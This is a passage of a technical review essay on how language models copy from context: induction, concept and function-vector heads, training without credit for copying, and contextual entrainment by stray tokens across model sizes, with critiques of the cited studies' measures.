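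Switching off one previous-token head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model impaired the ability of an induction head in the next layer to pick the right successor. The induction head still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it hardly distinguished those from the right order from the others. Previous-token heads therefore seem to pass on more than the single preceding token, probably by relaying information from layer to layer.

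### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed seemed to serve both kinds of copying. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, separated the two in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used words that the model reads as several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before the word is repeated, a head that copies one token at a time should raise the probability of "w", while a head that carries the whole word should also raise the probability of "ax", the next token.

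Feucht and colleagues looked for what they call concept induction heads by taking each head's output from a prompt in which a multi-token word had appeared before and inserting it into a prompt in which the word had not. If this made the word's second token more likely, the head was a candidate. They found token induction heads in the same way, but used random tokens and measured the likelihood of the next one. The two lists had little overlap. The concept heads attended mostly to the last token of a word, where models tend to store its meaning.

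In Llama 2 7B, removing the token heads ruined the copying of random tokens but left translation intact. Removing the concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not word-for-word copying. The model could still copy a list of English words after either removal, because either set of heads can do it. Two of the other models behaved similarly, while the results for Pythia 6.9B were less clear. The separation between the two kinds of head was also weaker for single-token words, which token heads may be able to help translate.

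After Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads, the model paraphrased a passage it was supposed to copy. "My comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", and other phrases in the sentence changed places. When copying a short piece of Python code, Llama 3 8B rewrote a loop as a single line.

The concept heads appear to carry meaning independently of language. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs from a prompt for translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and put them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child".

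These experiments test the literal rule and the looser one separately, and each describes some of the heads well. Olsson and colleagues had suggested instead that the same heads do both kinds of copying. Most of the evidence for induction heads comes from tests on random tokens, which can miss the heads that do the looser copying. Only the token heads should have much effect on the likelihood of repeated noise, because random tokens have no meaning for the concept heads to copy.

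### Heads that carry the task

A model also has to apply the right operation to a word it retrieves, which, depending on the task, may mean translating it, giving its antonym or copying it unchanged. Yin and Steinhardt studied heads that carry information about the task, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find these heads, they averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task, then inserted the average into a prompt whose answers they had shuffled. If this made the correct answer more likely, the head was carrying a representation of the task, called a function vector.

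The function-vector heads and induction heads were mostly different. In seven models, the top 2% of each kind did not overlap, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90–95% of heads. Removing the top induction heads could therefore also remove some that encode the task.

Yin and Steinhardt controlled for overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads by sparing the top 2% of one kind when they removed the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it a lot. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

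Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies, including Crosbie and Shutova's, attributed to induction heads effects that came from function-vector heads. This probably explains part of the disagreement, but the overlap among the highest-ranked heads is small, and the tasks also differed. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the right label always appeared somewhere in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt took most of their tasks from a collection that includes many whose answers aren't in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital.

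The comparison also favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them by their effect on few-shot tasks but chose induction heads by where they attend in random text. They tested the heads on different tasks from the ones used to choose them, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

These removals test whether heads that copy literally drive few-shot learning, and in larger models they mostly don't. The looser rule could still hold, since a function-vector head might build its representation of the task by matching similar examples. At least in translation, function-vector heads do something different from concept heads. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of function-vector heads between translation prompts, the language of the answer changed but its meaning did not.

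Many function-vector heads began as induction heads. Their induction scores rose early in training, then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads become induction heads. They speculate that literal copying helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, a model that never learned to copy well should also be bad at tasks whose answers are not in the prompt.

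### Training without credit for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, tested this prediction by training two models with a billion parameters each on the same 40 billion tokens. For one model, they left out of the training loss any token that had already followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. The model still saw these tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. The researchers call this method HAPAX, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

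The rule excluded 31.7% of all tokens, which shows how often a copying head can be useful in ordinary text. On 25 random tokens written out twice, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Among the tasks whose answer was in the prompt, 24 showed a clear difference between the two models, and the HAPAX model did worse on 23 of them.

Some tasks require the model to produce an answer instead of extracting it from the question. HAPAX did better on 13 of the 21 such tasks that showed a clear difference. The table shows some of the largest gains and losses, as percentage accuracy after five examples.

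| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Present tense to past tense | 54.6 | 78.8 |
| Singular to plural | 62.0 | 77.1 |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 |
| Sentiment of a text | 64.1 | 15.8 |
| Topic of a news story | 34.5 | 7.4 |
| Musician to instrument | 23.7 | 1.4 |

The last three tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples, where a copying head can copy it. When Şahin and colleagues excluded examples with the correct answer, HAPAX did better on 24 of 25 tasks. That control may be too strict, because in a task with only two labels it leaves only examples with the wrong one, so copying hurts performance. The results suggest that literal copying is unnecessary for learning to form plurals or name capitals from examples, but helps a lot when the model has to choose from a few labels.

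*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026), a later version, gives similar counts, with 13 of 22 tasks in the standard test and 26 of 28 without the correct answer. It adds that function-vector heads and concept heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and that the function-vector heads still mattered for tasks of this kind. This is evidence that these heads don't have to develop from literal copying.

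When training did not reward copying, the abrupt change early in training disappeared too. The HAPAX model's loss was higher at token 500 than at token 50, so by the measure of Olsson and colleagues it had no in-context learning. But on tokens that do not complete a repeated pair, both models improved with context by about the same amount, and this ability grew gradually. The sudden gain that Olsson and colleagues saw therefore seems to come from literal copying. Other kinds of in-context learning may start differently. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi found that a model that has to infer a task from examples goes through several phases, with a new circuit in each.

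HAPAX weakens literal copying but does not eliminate it. One head still matched repeated tokens almost perfectly, although six of the ten best-matching heads lowered the probability of the correct token. Some matching may arise almost by default. When Şahin and colleagues gave an untrained network the output of a layer with previous-token heads, a few of its later heads already put extra attention on the right positions.

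The training rule also allowed looser kinds of copying. The model still got credit for predicting a single token that had appeared before, so it could still learn the kind of preference seen in contextual entrainment. It also got credit for pairs that differed only slightly, such as "National" with and without a leading space.

A stricter version also excluded pairs of similar tokens, which removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss and lowered accuracy on repeated random tokens by 89%. This model did worse than the ordinary one on most tasks in the standard test, perhaps because it had much less to learn from, but better on all but one of the translation tasks. Words in different languages usually fell below the similarity threshold, so the model was still trained to translate. The translation results again suggest that translation does not depend on literal copying, but they provide little evidence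 against the looser rule, which the training still encouraged.

### Recalling lists and following walks

If larger models fit fresh noise better because they copy less readily, smaller models must copy too readily. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check this in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*. They gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 500 common English words in random order, then repeated a word from the middle of the list and measured the probability the models assigned to the word that had followed it.

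On average, the base version of Gemma 2 9B gave that word a probability of 7%. The base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 gave it less than 0.2%, the probability it would have if all 500 words were equally likely. In Qwen, it still stood out from the rest. Removing 100 induction heads lowered Gemma's figure to 0.2%.

With a copying weight of 0.07 instead of 0.9, the loss from false matches around the 1,000th token of fresh noise falls from 0.05 nats per token to 0.0015. Models of this size already ignore most false matches, so an even larger model would gain almost nothing by ignoring more.

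Bajaj and colleagues also tried a prompt that makes the need to copy obvious. It contained nine lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and then a tenth list for the model to reproduce. The instruction-tuned Llama followed one letter with the correct next one 98% of the time. This fell to 28% when they removed its top 50 induction heads, and to 90% when they removed 50 random heads. Removing 100 random heads, however, did almost as much damage as removing the top 100 induction heads.

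Their ranking of the heads may be unreliable, because they report an average induction score of 0.34 across all heads of the base Llama 3.1 model, while Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads in the previous version scored 0.3 or more. Still, both experiments test literal copying, and their results support the usual view of what these heads do.

Literal copying can also explain behaviour that looks more sophisticated. Researchers had earlier arranged 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and given Llama 3.1 8B a random walk between neighbouring words. After about 1,000 steps, the model put 90% of its probability on neighbours of the current word. Its internal representations of the words had also come to resemble the grid, which made it look as if the model was using them as a map to predict the next word.

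*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) points out that the model can find a valid next step by copying, without a map, because every word that followed the current one earlier in the walk is its neighbour. Removing the top four induction heads lowered accuracy from 90% to about 60%, and removing 32 lowered it to 40%, whereas removing 32 random heads lowered it only to 85%. Removing the induction heads left the grid visible in the representations, but removing the previous-token heads made it disappear. The previous-token heads mix each word's representation with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Mixing random vectors in this way once was enough to produce a similar grid.

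The remaining 40% is twice what guessing evenly among the 16 words would achieve, and it kept rising as the context grew, so some other mechanism may be involved. That mechanism could be very simple. A random walk can always go back a step, so the word before the current one is always a valid answer, and a head that repeats recent words would do well.

*Belief or Circuitry* (Kowalyshyn, 2026) argues that the model both copies and infers the structure of the graph. Transplanting late-layer activations from one prompt to another almost fully carried over a preference for one type of graph. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because late layers are close to the output and the transplant may just carry over a finished prediction.

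### A built-in copying module

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) does the opposite of an ablation by adding a better copying mechanism to transformers. The added module points to earlier positions and copies the tokens there. The final prediction is a weighted average of the ordinary prediction and the copied one. This is the same form as the simplified mixture used earlier, but here the network actually computes the average and learns how much weight to give copying at each position.

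Godey and Artzi gave models sequences of uniformly random tokens written out twice and measured the loss on the second copy. The 1.7-billion-parameter models with the module predicted the second copy almost perfectly, provided at least some of their layers could attend to the whole text. An ordinary transformer of the same size got worse as the sequences grew. At 1,024 tokens per copy, its loss on the second copy was 13.8 nats, worse than the 10.8 of a uniform guess, even though the full text was well within its training length.

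A typical repeated token thus got about a twentieth of the probability that a uniform guess would give it. Niu and colleagues found nearly perfect copying in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, but they used short sequences of common words, while uniform draws are mostly rare tokens. A study of repeated noise could therefore find almost any amount of copying, depending on the length of the repeat and the choice of tokens.

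Godey and Artzi also counted fewer induction heads in the models with the module: 4 on 128-token sequences, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor guide to how well a model copies, at least when another part of the network can also copy.

Godey and Artzi trace much of the difficulty to the output layer, which turns a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers into scores for the entire vocabulary. During training, most of the error signal is lost as it passes back through this layer, and more is lost when the vector is narrow compared with the vocabulary. In a task where each sequence repeats a single symbol, an ordinary model with 135 million parameters reached only 34% accuracy with a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols. With the module, which gives the signal a second path back, the model solved the task. When they blocked that second path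 in ordinary pretraining, most of the module's benefit disappeared.

This suggests a new reason why larger models might fit repeated noise better. Their vectors are usually wider, so they may learn to copy rare tokens more easily even if their induction circuits work the same way. Godey and Artzi report the test on repeated random tokens only for 1.7-billion-parameter models, so the idea remains untested.

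Much better literal copying improved scores on ordinary benchmarks only slightly. With full attention, average accuracy without examples rose from 62.5% to 63.1%. On long prompts with worked examples, the average score rose from 20.7 to 28.3, but those prompts were longer than the texts the models had trained on, so part of the gain may come from better handling of length. The module can use any kind of similarity to find where to copy from, but it can only copy exact tokens. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the looser rule, which allows the copied token to change.

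### Could an experiment refute the looser rule?

In its most general form, the looser rule is nearly impossible to refute. In the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the examples show that the answer should be a capital, and the model learned in training that Egypt's capital is Cairo. The answer "Cairo" could still be called a loose copy, since Egypt resembles China and Cairo resembles Beijing, but that resemblance doesn't single out Cairo, because Shanghai resembles Beijing too. If every answer that depends on earlier examples counts as a loose copy, the rule covers all few-shot learning by definition.

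The copy-and-complete account can be proven wrong if the heads and the kind of similarity are specified in advance. Feucht and colleagues selected concept heads for their role in copying long words. They then found that translation depended on these heads but copying random tokens did not, though either result could have turned out otherwise.

Function vectors are harder to explain with the rule. Researchers can extract one from a set of examples and insert it into a prompt that has no examples to match, and the model will still do the task. A defender of the rule could reply that the matching happened earlier, when the model built the vector from the examples.

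That reply can be tested by hiding examples. If the model builds the vector by matching, hiding the examples most similar to the question should do much more harm than hiding the others. If it combines all the examples into a general description of the task, it should matter much less which ones are missing. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) found something closer to the second process in Gemma 2 2B. On five tasks, the lower layers built a representation of each example, partly from the examples before it, and the higher layers then combined this information. The model therefore does more than look up the nearest example and copy what followed, though similar examples may still have a larger role than others.

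## 2025 to 2026: a single stray token in the prompt

Copy-and-complete applies only when the current token has appeared before. If a word appears once at the start of a prompt and nothing later matches its surroundings, the rule does not predict that the word will appear again. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that language models still assign such a word a higher probability, and they named this effect contextual entrainment.

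They took facts from 15 relations, such as countries and their capitals, and turned each fact into an unfinished statement or question. They then put one of four kinds of context in front of it. The table shows an example of each kind for the query "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are".

| Kind of context | Example | Token whose logit they tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
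| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

The random tokens came from the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, so they were ordinary words rather than uniform draws from a vocabulary. For each prompt, Niu and colleagues compared the token's logit with and without the context. The logit rose with all four kinds of context in all five models they tested. The next table gives the averages for random tokens.

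| Model | Rise in logit | Probability without context | Probability with context | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1.44 | 0.018% | 0.23% | 13 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.89 | 0.043% | 0.55% | 13 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.91 | 0.036% | 0.97% | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.01 | 0.034% | 0.35% | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 4.33 | 0.0035% | 0.36% | 100 |

A random token became 10 to 100 times as probable, yet its average probability stayed below 1%. Llama 3.1 8B's average logit for the token rose nearly three times as much as GPT-2 XL's, but its average probability grew by a smaller factor. The two measures can rank models differently because an average probability depends mostly on the few prompts where the token was already fairly likely, while an average logit gives every prompt equal weight.

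The context also affected the right answer's logit. A random token lowered it by 0.4 to 2.2, but a related statement raised it in every model. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama 3.1 8B first favoured "love" and "football". After a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia, it favoured "Spanish".

### Why this is not induction

In the mango query, the current token is "are", which last appeared just before "mangoes", so an induction head would make "mangoes" more likely. "Promotion" comes first in the prompt, so no token precedes it for an induction head to match.

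The random context is the cleanest test of entrainment because the related and counterfactual examples do not rule out induction in this way. In "bananas are white", "white" follows "are", and the query also ends in "are", so plain copy-and-complete could produce some of the rise.

Niu and colleagues give a second reason for treating entrainment as distinct from induction. Counterfactual statements had a stronger effect than true ones, whereas Olsson and colleagues had described literal copying as largely independent of what the tokens are. This second reason is weaker, because the copying tests on Pythia models showed that literal copying also depends on the tokens, working worse for rare ones.

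Entrainment is closer to the crude copying in one-layer models, where a head raises the probability of earlier tokens that could plausibly come next. But entrainment does not require the token to be plausible, since it also raises the probability of "Promotion" where the next word should be a colour.

The same heads may do both kinds of copying, with and without a matching earlier token. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, selected ten copying heads in each of five models with up to 8 billion parameters. They first gave the models sequences in which A B appeared and A came up again, then replaced the first A with a different token, so that B no longer followed a match for the later A. The copying heads kept 7–26% of their direct push towards B, so most of that push had depended on the match. A separate set of induction heads kept at most 4%. Kukreja and colleagues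 call the part that survives "parroting".

### Entrainment heads

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B a learnable on/off switch. They optimised the switches to raise the right answer's logit relative to the distracting token's, with a penalty for each head switched off. Depending on the relation, this turned off 30 to 110 heads, about 3% to 11% of the total.

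For countries and capitals, it chose 36 heads. With all heads on, a distracting context raised the wrong capital's logit by 4.24 and moved that capital from about 1,757th place in the model's ranking to 38th. With the 36 heads off, the logit rose by only 0.14 and the wrong capital stayed around 1,290th. Turning the heads off lowered accuracy on simple few-shot tasks, such as translating words and correcting spelling, by a few percentage points at most.

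For some relations, switching off the heads did much more than undo entrainment. With fruit colours, the right answer leads the distracting one by only about 3 logits when there is no context. Switching off the chosen heads with the context present raised that lead to 13.8. The optimisation objective rewarded widening the gap even after the context's effect was gone, so some of the chosen heads may raise the logits of colour words in general, without copying anything from the prompt. The search also used statements of facts, so it does not establish that the same heads raise the logit of a lone random word.

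Niu and colleagues found different sets of entrainment heads for different relations and concluded that each relation has its own. But five searches on the same relation also returned different sets. Any two of these sets shared 32% to 55% of the heads found in either. That overlap is far above chance, but much of the difference between relations could still come from variation between searches.

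Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, argue instead for a shared core. They ran separate searches on 19 relations in Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 80 heads each time, and one search on a mixture of relations. Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 also turned up in at least one separate search, though 19 random sets of 80 would include about 63 of them. The average overlap is better evidence, since a separate search shared about 33 heads with the mixed one, against 6 expected by chance. Switching off the mixed set also counteracted distraction slightly better, on average, than switching off the set found for the specific relation.

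However, their prompts had the form "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The word "is" comes before "Tokyo" and also ends the prompt, so the shared core could include ordinary induction heads.

The rise in the distracting token's logit and the fall in the right answer's seem to be largely separate effects. When Kukreja and colleagues stopped eight copying heads from attending to an irrelevant context, the right answer's logit moved by no more than about 0.1. They then looked for heads whose support for the right answer weakened when the context appeared. In Llama 3.1 8B, none of the top 20 was among the 36 entrainment heads for capitals. The expected overlap by chance is less than one head, so the absence of overlap is weak evidence by itself. But the two groups are also at different depths, with 17 of the 20 in the last third of the network, compared with 3 of the 36.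 The 20 heads supported the answer less mainly because they carried less information from the question, not because the stray words directly counted against the answer.

### How the effect changes with model size

In April 2026, Kukreja and colleagues published a study of entrainment across model sizes. It covered seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters and six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion, using about 4.3 million prompts of the same four kinds. They fitted a power law,

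E(N) = a N^b,

where E is the average rise in the distracting token's logit and N the number of parameters. A positive exponent b means that the effect grows with size.

| Context | Cerebras-GPT, smallest to largest | Exponent | Pythia, smallest to largest | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.82 to 1.97 | +0.22 | 1.68 to 2.78 | +0.16 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 to 4.61 | +0.09 | 2.09 to 2.72 | +0.08 |
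| Related | 7.06 to 3.90 | −0.13 | 4.78 to 3.69 | −0.09 |
| Counterfactual | 9.69 to 2.30 | −0.33 | 4.85 to 2.06 | −0.26 |

A tenfold increase in model size multiplies the rise by about 1.65 when the exponent is +0.22 and roughly halves it when the exponent is −0.33. The signs agree across two model families trained by different organisations, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

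Kukreja and colleagues explain the split by two opposed tendencies that both strengthen with model size: reproducing whatever appeared in the context, and filtering out content that conflicts with what the model knows. They suggest that filtering is stronger when the context has meaning, but that it doesn't apply to a random word because the word doesn't contradict anything the model knows.

The irrelevant statements fit this explanation poorly. Kukreja and colleagues group them with random words as lacking content that could be true or false, but "Dolphins are mammals" is true. The data divide by whether the context is relevant to the question. Having learned the correct capital might lead a model to discount a statement about capitals, but not one about dolphins.

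The power law also only roughly fits the results for random tokens. In Cerebras-GPT, the rise barely changed from 111 million to 590 million parameters (0.82 to 0.87), doubled to 1.76 by 2.7 billion, and then increased only slightly to 1.97 at 13 billion. These results look more like an S-shaped curve levelling off, and extending either curve to larger models from seven points would be risky. The effect also differs greatly between model families. In the experiments of Niu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had a rise of 4.01, twice that of the larger 13-billion-parameter Cerebras model.

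### Are larger models more prone to copying?

Kukreja and colleagues say of their random-word result that the largest models are twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens as the smallest. The rise in logit from adding context did more than double, but in Cerebras-GPT half of that growth comes from a lower starting point. The random token's average logit without context fell from −1.70 in the smallest model to −2.27 in the largest, while its average logit with context rose from −0.87 to −0.30.

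Raw logits are hard to compare between models because only differences between logits affect probabilities. The study also reports a safer measure, the gap between the logits of the right answer and the stray token. The exponential of this gap gives the odds of the right answer against the stray token.

| Model | Odds of stray token to right answer, no context | Odds with the stray token in the prompt | Increase in odds |
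|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT 111M | 1 to 530 | 1 to 255 | 2.1 times |
| Cerebras-GPT 13B | 1 to 33,500 | 1 to 3,790 | 8.8 times |
| Pythia 410M | 1 to 4,870 | 1 to 1,150 | 4.2 times |
| Pythia 12B | 1 to 79,200 | 1 to 9,410 | 8.4 times |

The context therefore has a bigger effect on the larger models, and by this measure the difference in Cerebras-GPT is about fourfold, more than the headline suggests. But with the stray word in the prompt, that word's odds are about 15 times lower in the 13-billion-parameter model (a gap of 8.24 logits) than in the smallest one (5.54 logits). On these averages, the larger model is the better choice for someone worried that a model will answer "Calculator" when asked for the capital of Germany.

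The larger model's advantage comes from knowing the answer. Its gap without context is 4.15 logits wider than the small model's, and the stray word's stronger pull offsets only 1.45 of that. On a question that neither model could answer, the larger model might have no advantage and still be pulled more strongly by the stray word.

Average logits also don't show how often a model errs. Suppose one model has a gap of 8 on every prompt, and another has a gap of 9 on 95% of prompts and −1 on the rest. The second has a larger average gap, 8.5, but scores the stray word higher on one prompt in twenty, which the first never does. The reported gaps for Pythia also differ slightly from the differences between the reported logits. Recalculating the gaps from the logits changes the numbers but not the direction.

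Kukreja and colleagues did not examine heads or circuits in this study, so the growing effect cannot be attributed to parroting, induction or any other mechanism inside the models.

### What entrainment would do to random text

Suppose these increases in odds carried over to a passage of random tokens, and a small and a large model otherwise guessed uniformly over 50,000 tokens. Each token already seen would then be 2.1 times as likely as any unseen token in the small model and 8.8 times as likely in the large one.

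On uniform fresh noise, only 0.2% of the vocabulary has appeared after 100 tokens. Favouring those tokens raises the expected loss by 0.0007 nats in the small model and 0.011 in the large one. Entrainment would therefore make the larger model fit such noise very slightly worse.

If the noise uses only 300 of the 50,000 tokens, and all 300 have appeared, the result reverses. The small model's loss falls from 10.8 to 10.1 nats and the large model's to 8.7. Entrainment that grows with size could then produce a large trend in favour of bigger models through copying alone, without copy-and-complete, even though the order of the earlier tokens doesn't help predict the next one.

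The calculation makes the big assumption that increases measured with one stray word in front of an English question also apply to a long run of noise. In a long run, many earlier tokens compete for the same heads, and the effect on each could be much smaller.

### False statements and flipped labels

The falling effect of false statements seems to conflict with the finding that larger models are more willing to follow flipped labels. The prompts Kukreja and colleagues used make the conflict stronger. Their false statements are about the subject of the question, as in "The capital of Germany is Munich. The capital of Germany is", whereas Niu and colleagues used a different subject, such as bananas before a question on mangoes. In the Germany prompt the whole prefix recurs, so an induction head has an ideal match for copying "Munich".

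The smallest Cerebras model followed it, favouring the false answer over the right one by 5.53 logits, or about 250 to 1. The largest favoured the right answer by 1.03 logits, or nearly 3 to 1. An improvement in copying as models grow cannot explain that change by itself, so something else must increasingly outweigh the copying. The obvious candidate is knowledge of the answer.

About a third of the drop from 9.69 to 2.30 again comes from different starting points. Without any context, the false answer's logit rose with model size from 3.65 to 6.19, perhaps because larger models have learned that Munich is at least a German city. The other two thirds come from a lower logit with the context present.

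The number of examples probably explains much of the remaining conflict. A single false statement looks like a mistake, so it makes sense for a model that has learned the fact to discount it. Sixteen reviews with consistently reversed labels look like a new convention, which the model should follow to predict the next label. A larger model could be better both at relying on prior knowledge after one contradiction and at overriding it after many.

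The kind of knowledge also differs, because a city's status as a capital is a fact about the world, while the prompt's author chooses which word marks a good review. The model sizes hardly overlap either. The clearest evidence on flipped labels came from PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters, and the largest Cerebras model has 13 billion.

An experiment could separate these explanations by showing models of several sizes a list of false capitals, varying the number from 1 to 16. All of them would follow one rule, such as naming each country's second city. If the number of examples is what matters, larger models should resist the first few more strongly than smaller models do, then switch to following the rule. None of the studies of entrainment has tried this.

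### Newer models

Cerebras-GPT and Pythia both date from 2023. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) tested 26 models with up to 72 billion parameters from seven families, including several sizes of Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They put a sentence in the prompt before a question, then scored the same sentence as the answer and measured how much its presence in the prompt raised its average log probability per token.

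For statements of opinion, the rise was smaller in larger models, falling from 3.91 nats per token in the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 3.35 in the one with 32 billion. True statements about a different subject showed the same trend. For false statements about the subject of the question, the rise grew slightly with model size, the reverse of what Kukreja and colleagues found.

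Both trends could arise without any change in copying. Once a sentence is in the context, a model of any size may predict a repeat almost perfectly. The rise then mostly measures how badly the model predicted the sentence beforehand. In an invented example, two models have losses of 4.1 and 3.55 nats per token without the context and both reach 0.2 with it, so their gains are 3.9 and 3.35. Larger models already predict ordinary sentences better, so they have less to gain. But they may give a false sentence such as "Tokyo is part of France" a lower probability beforehand than smaller models do, which would leave them more to gain.

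Scoring a whole sentence also reintroduces induction, because after the first few words of "Paris is part of France", every further word follows a prefix that appeared in the prompt. The measure therefore reflects the copying of repeated text more than the effect of stray tokens.

Liu and Chu also scored sentences that were not in the prompt. These became more probable too, and the gain grew with model size in all four families. For one type of sentence, the gain rose from roughly 0.4–0.6 nats per token in the smallest models to 0.8–1.0 in the largest. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models pick up more of the context's topic and style, while smaller ones depend more on its exact tokens. That would be a looser use of context than copying words, consistent with the other signs that larger models match more loosely.

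The effect is strong enough to change what models write. A true but unhelpful statement about another subject cut the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 79% to 45%, and a false one about the subject itself cut it to 22%. The instruction-tuned version fell less, from 79% to 73% and 55%. Liu and Chu also found heads that appeared in the searches for at least half of their 16 relations. Switching off these shared heads, 2% to 4% of the total, cut the average rise in the repeated sentence's log probability from 2.02 to 1.11 nats per token.

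None of their prompts contained a lone random word. Zheng and Shi did not use one either, and their models all had 7 to 8 billion parameters. Outside Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, the best evidence on size still comes from the two Llama 2 models that Niu and colleagues tested. A random token's logit rose by 1.89 in the model with 7 billion parameters and by 3.91 in the one with 13 billion. This agrees with the trend of the effect growing with size, but it is only two models, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement across the sizes of a newer family.
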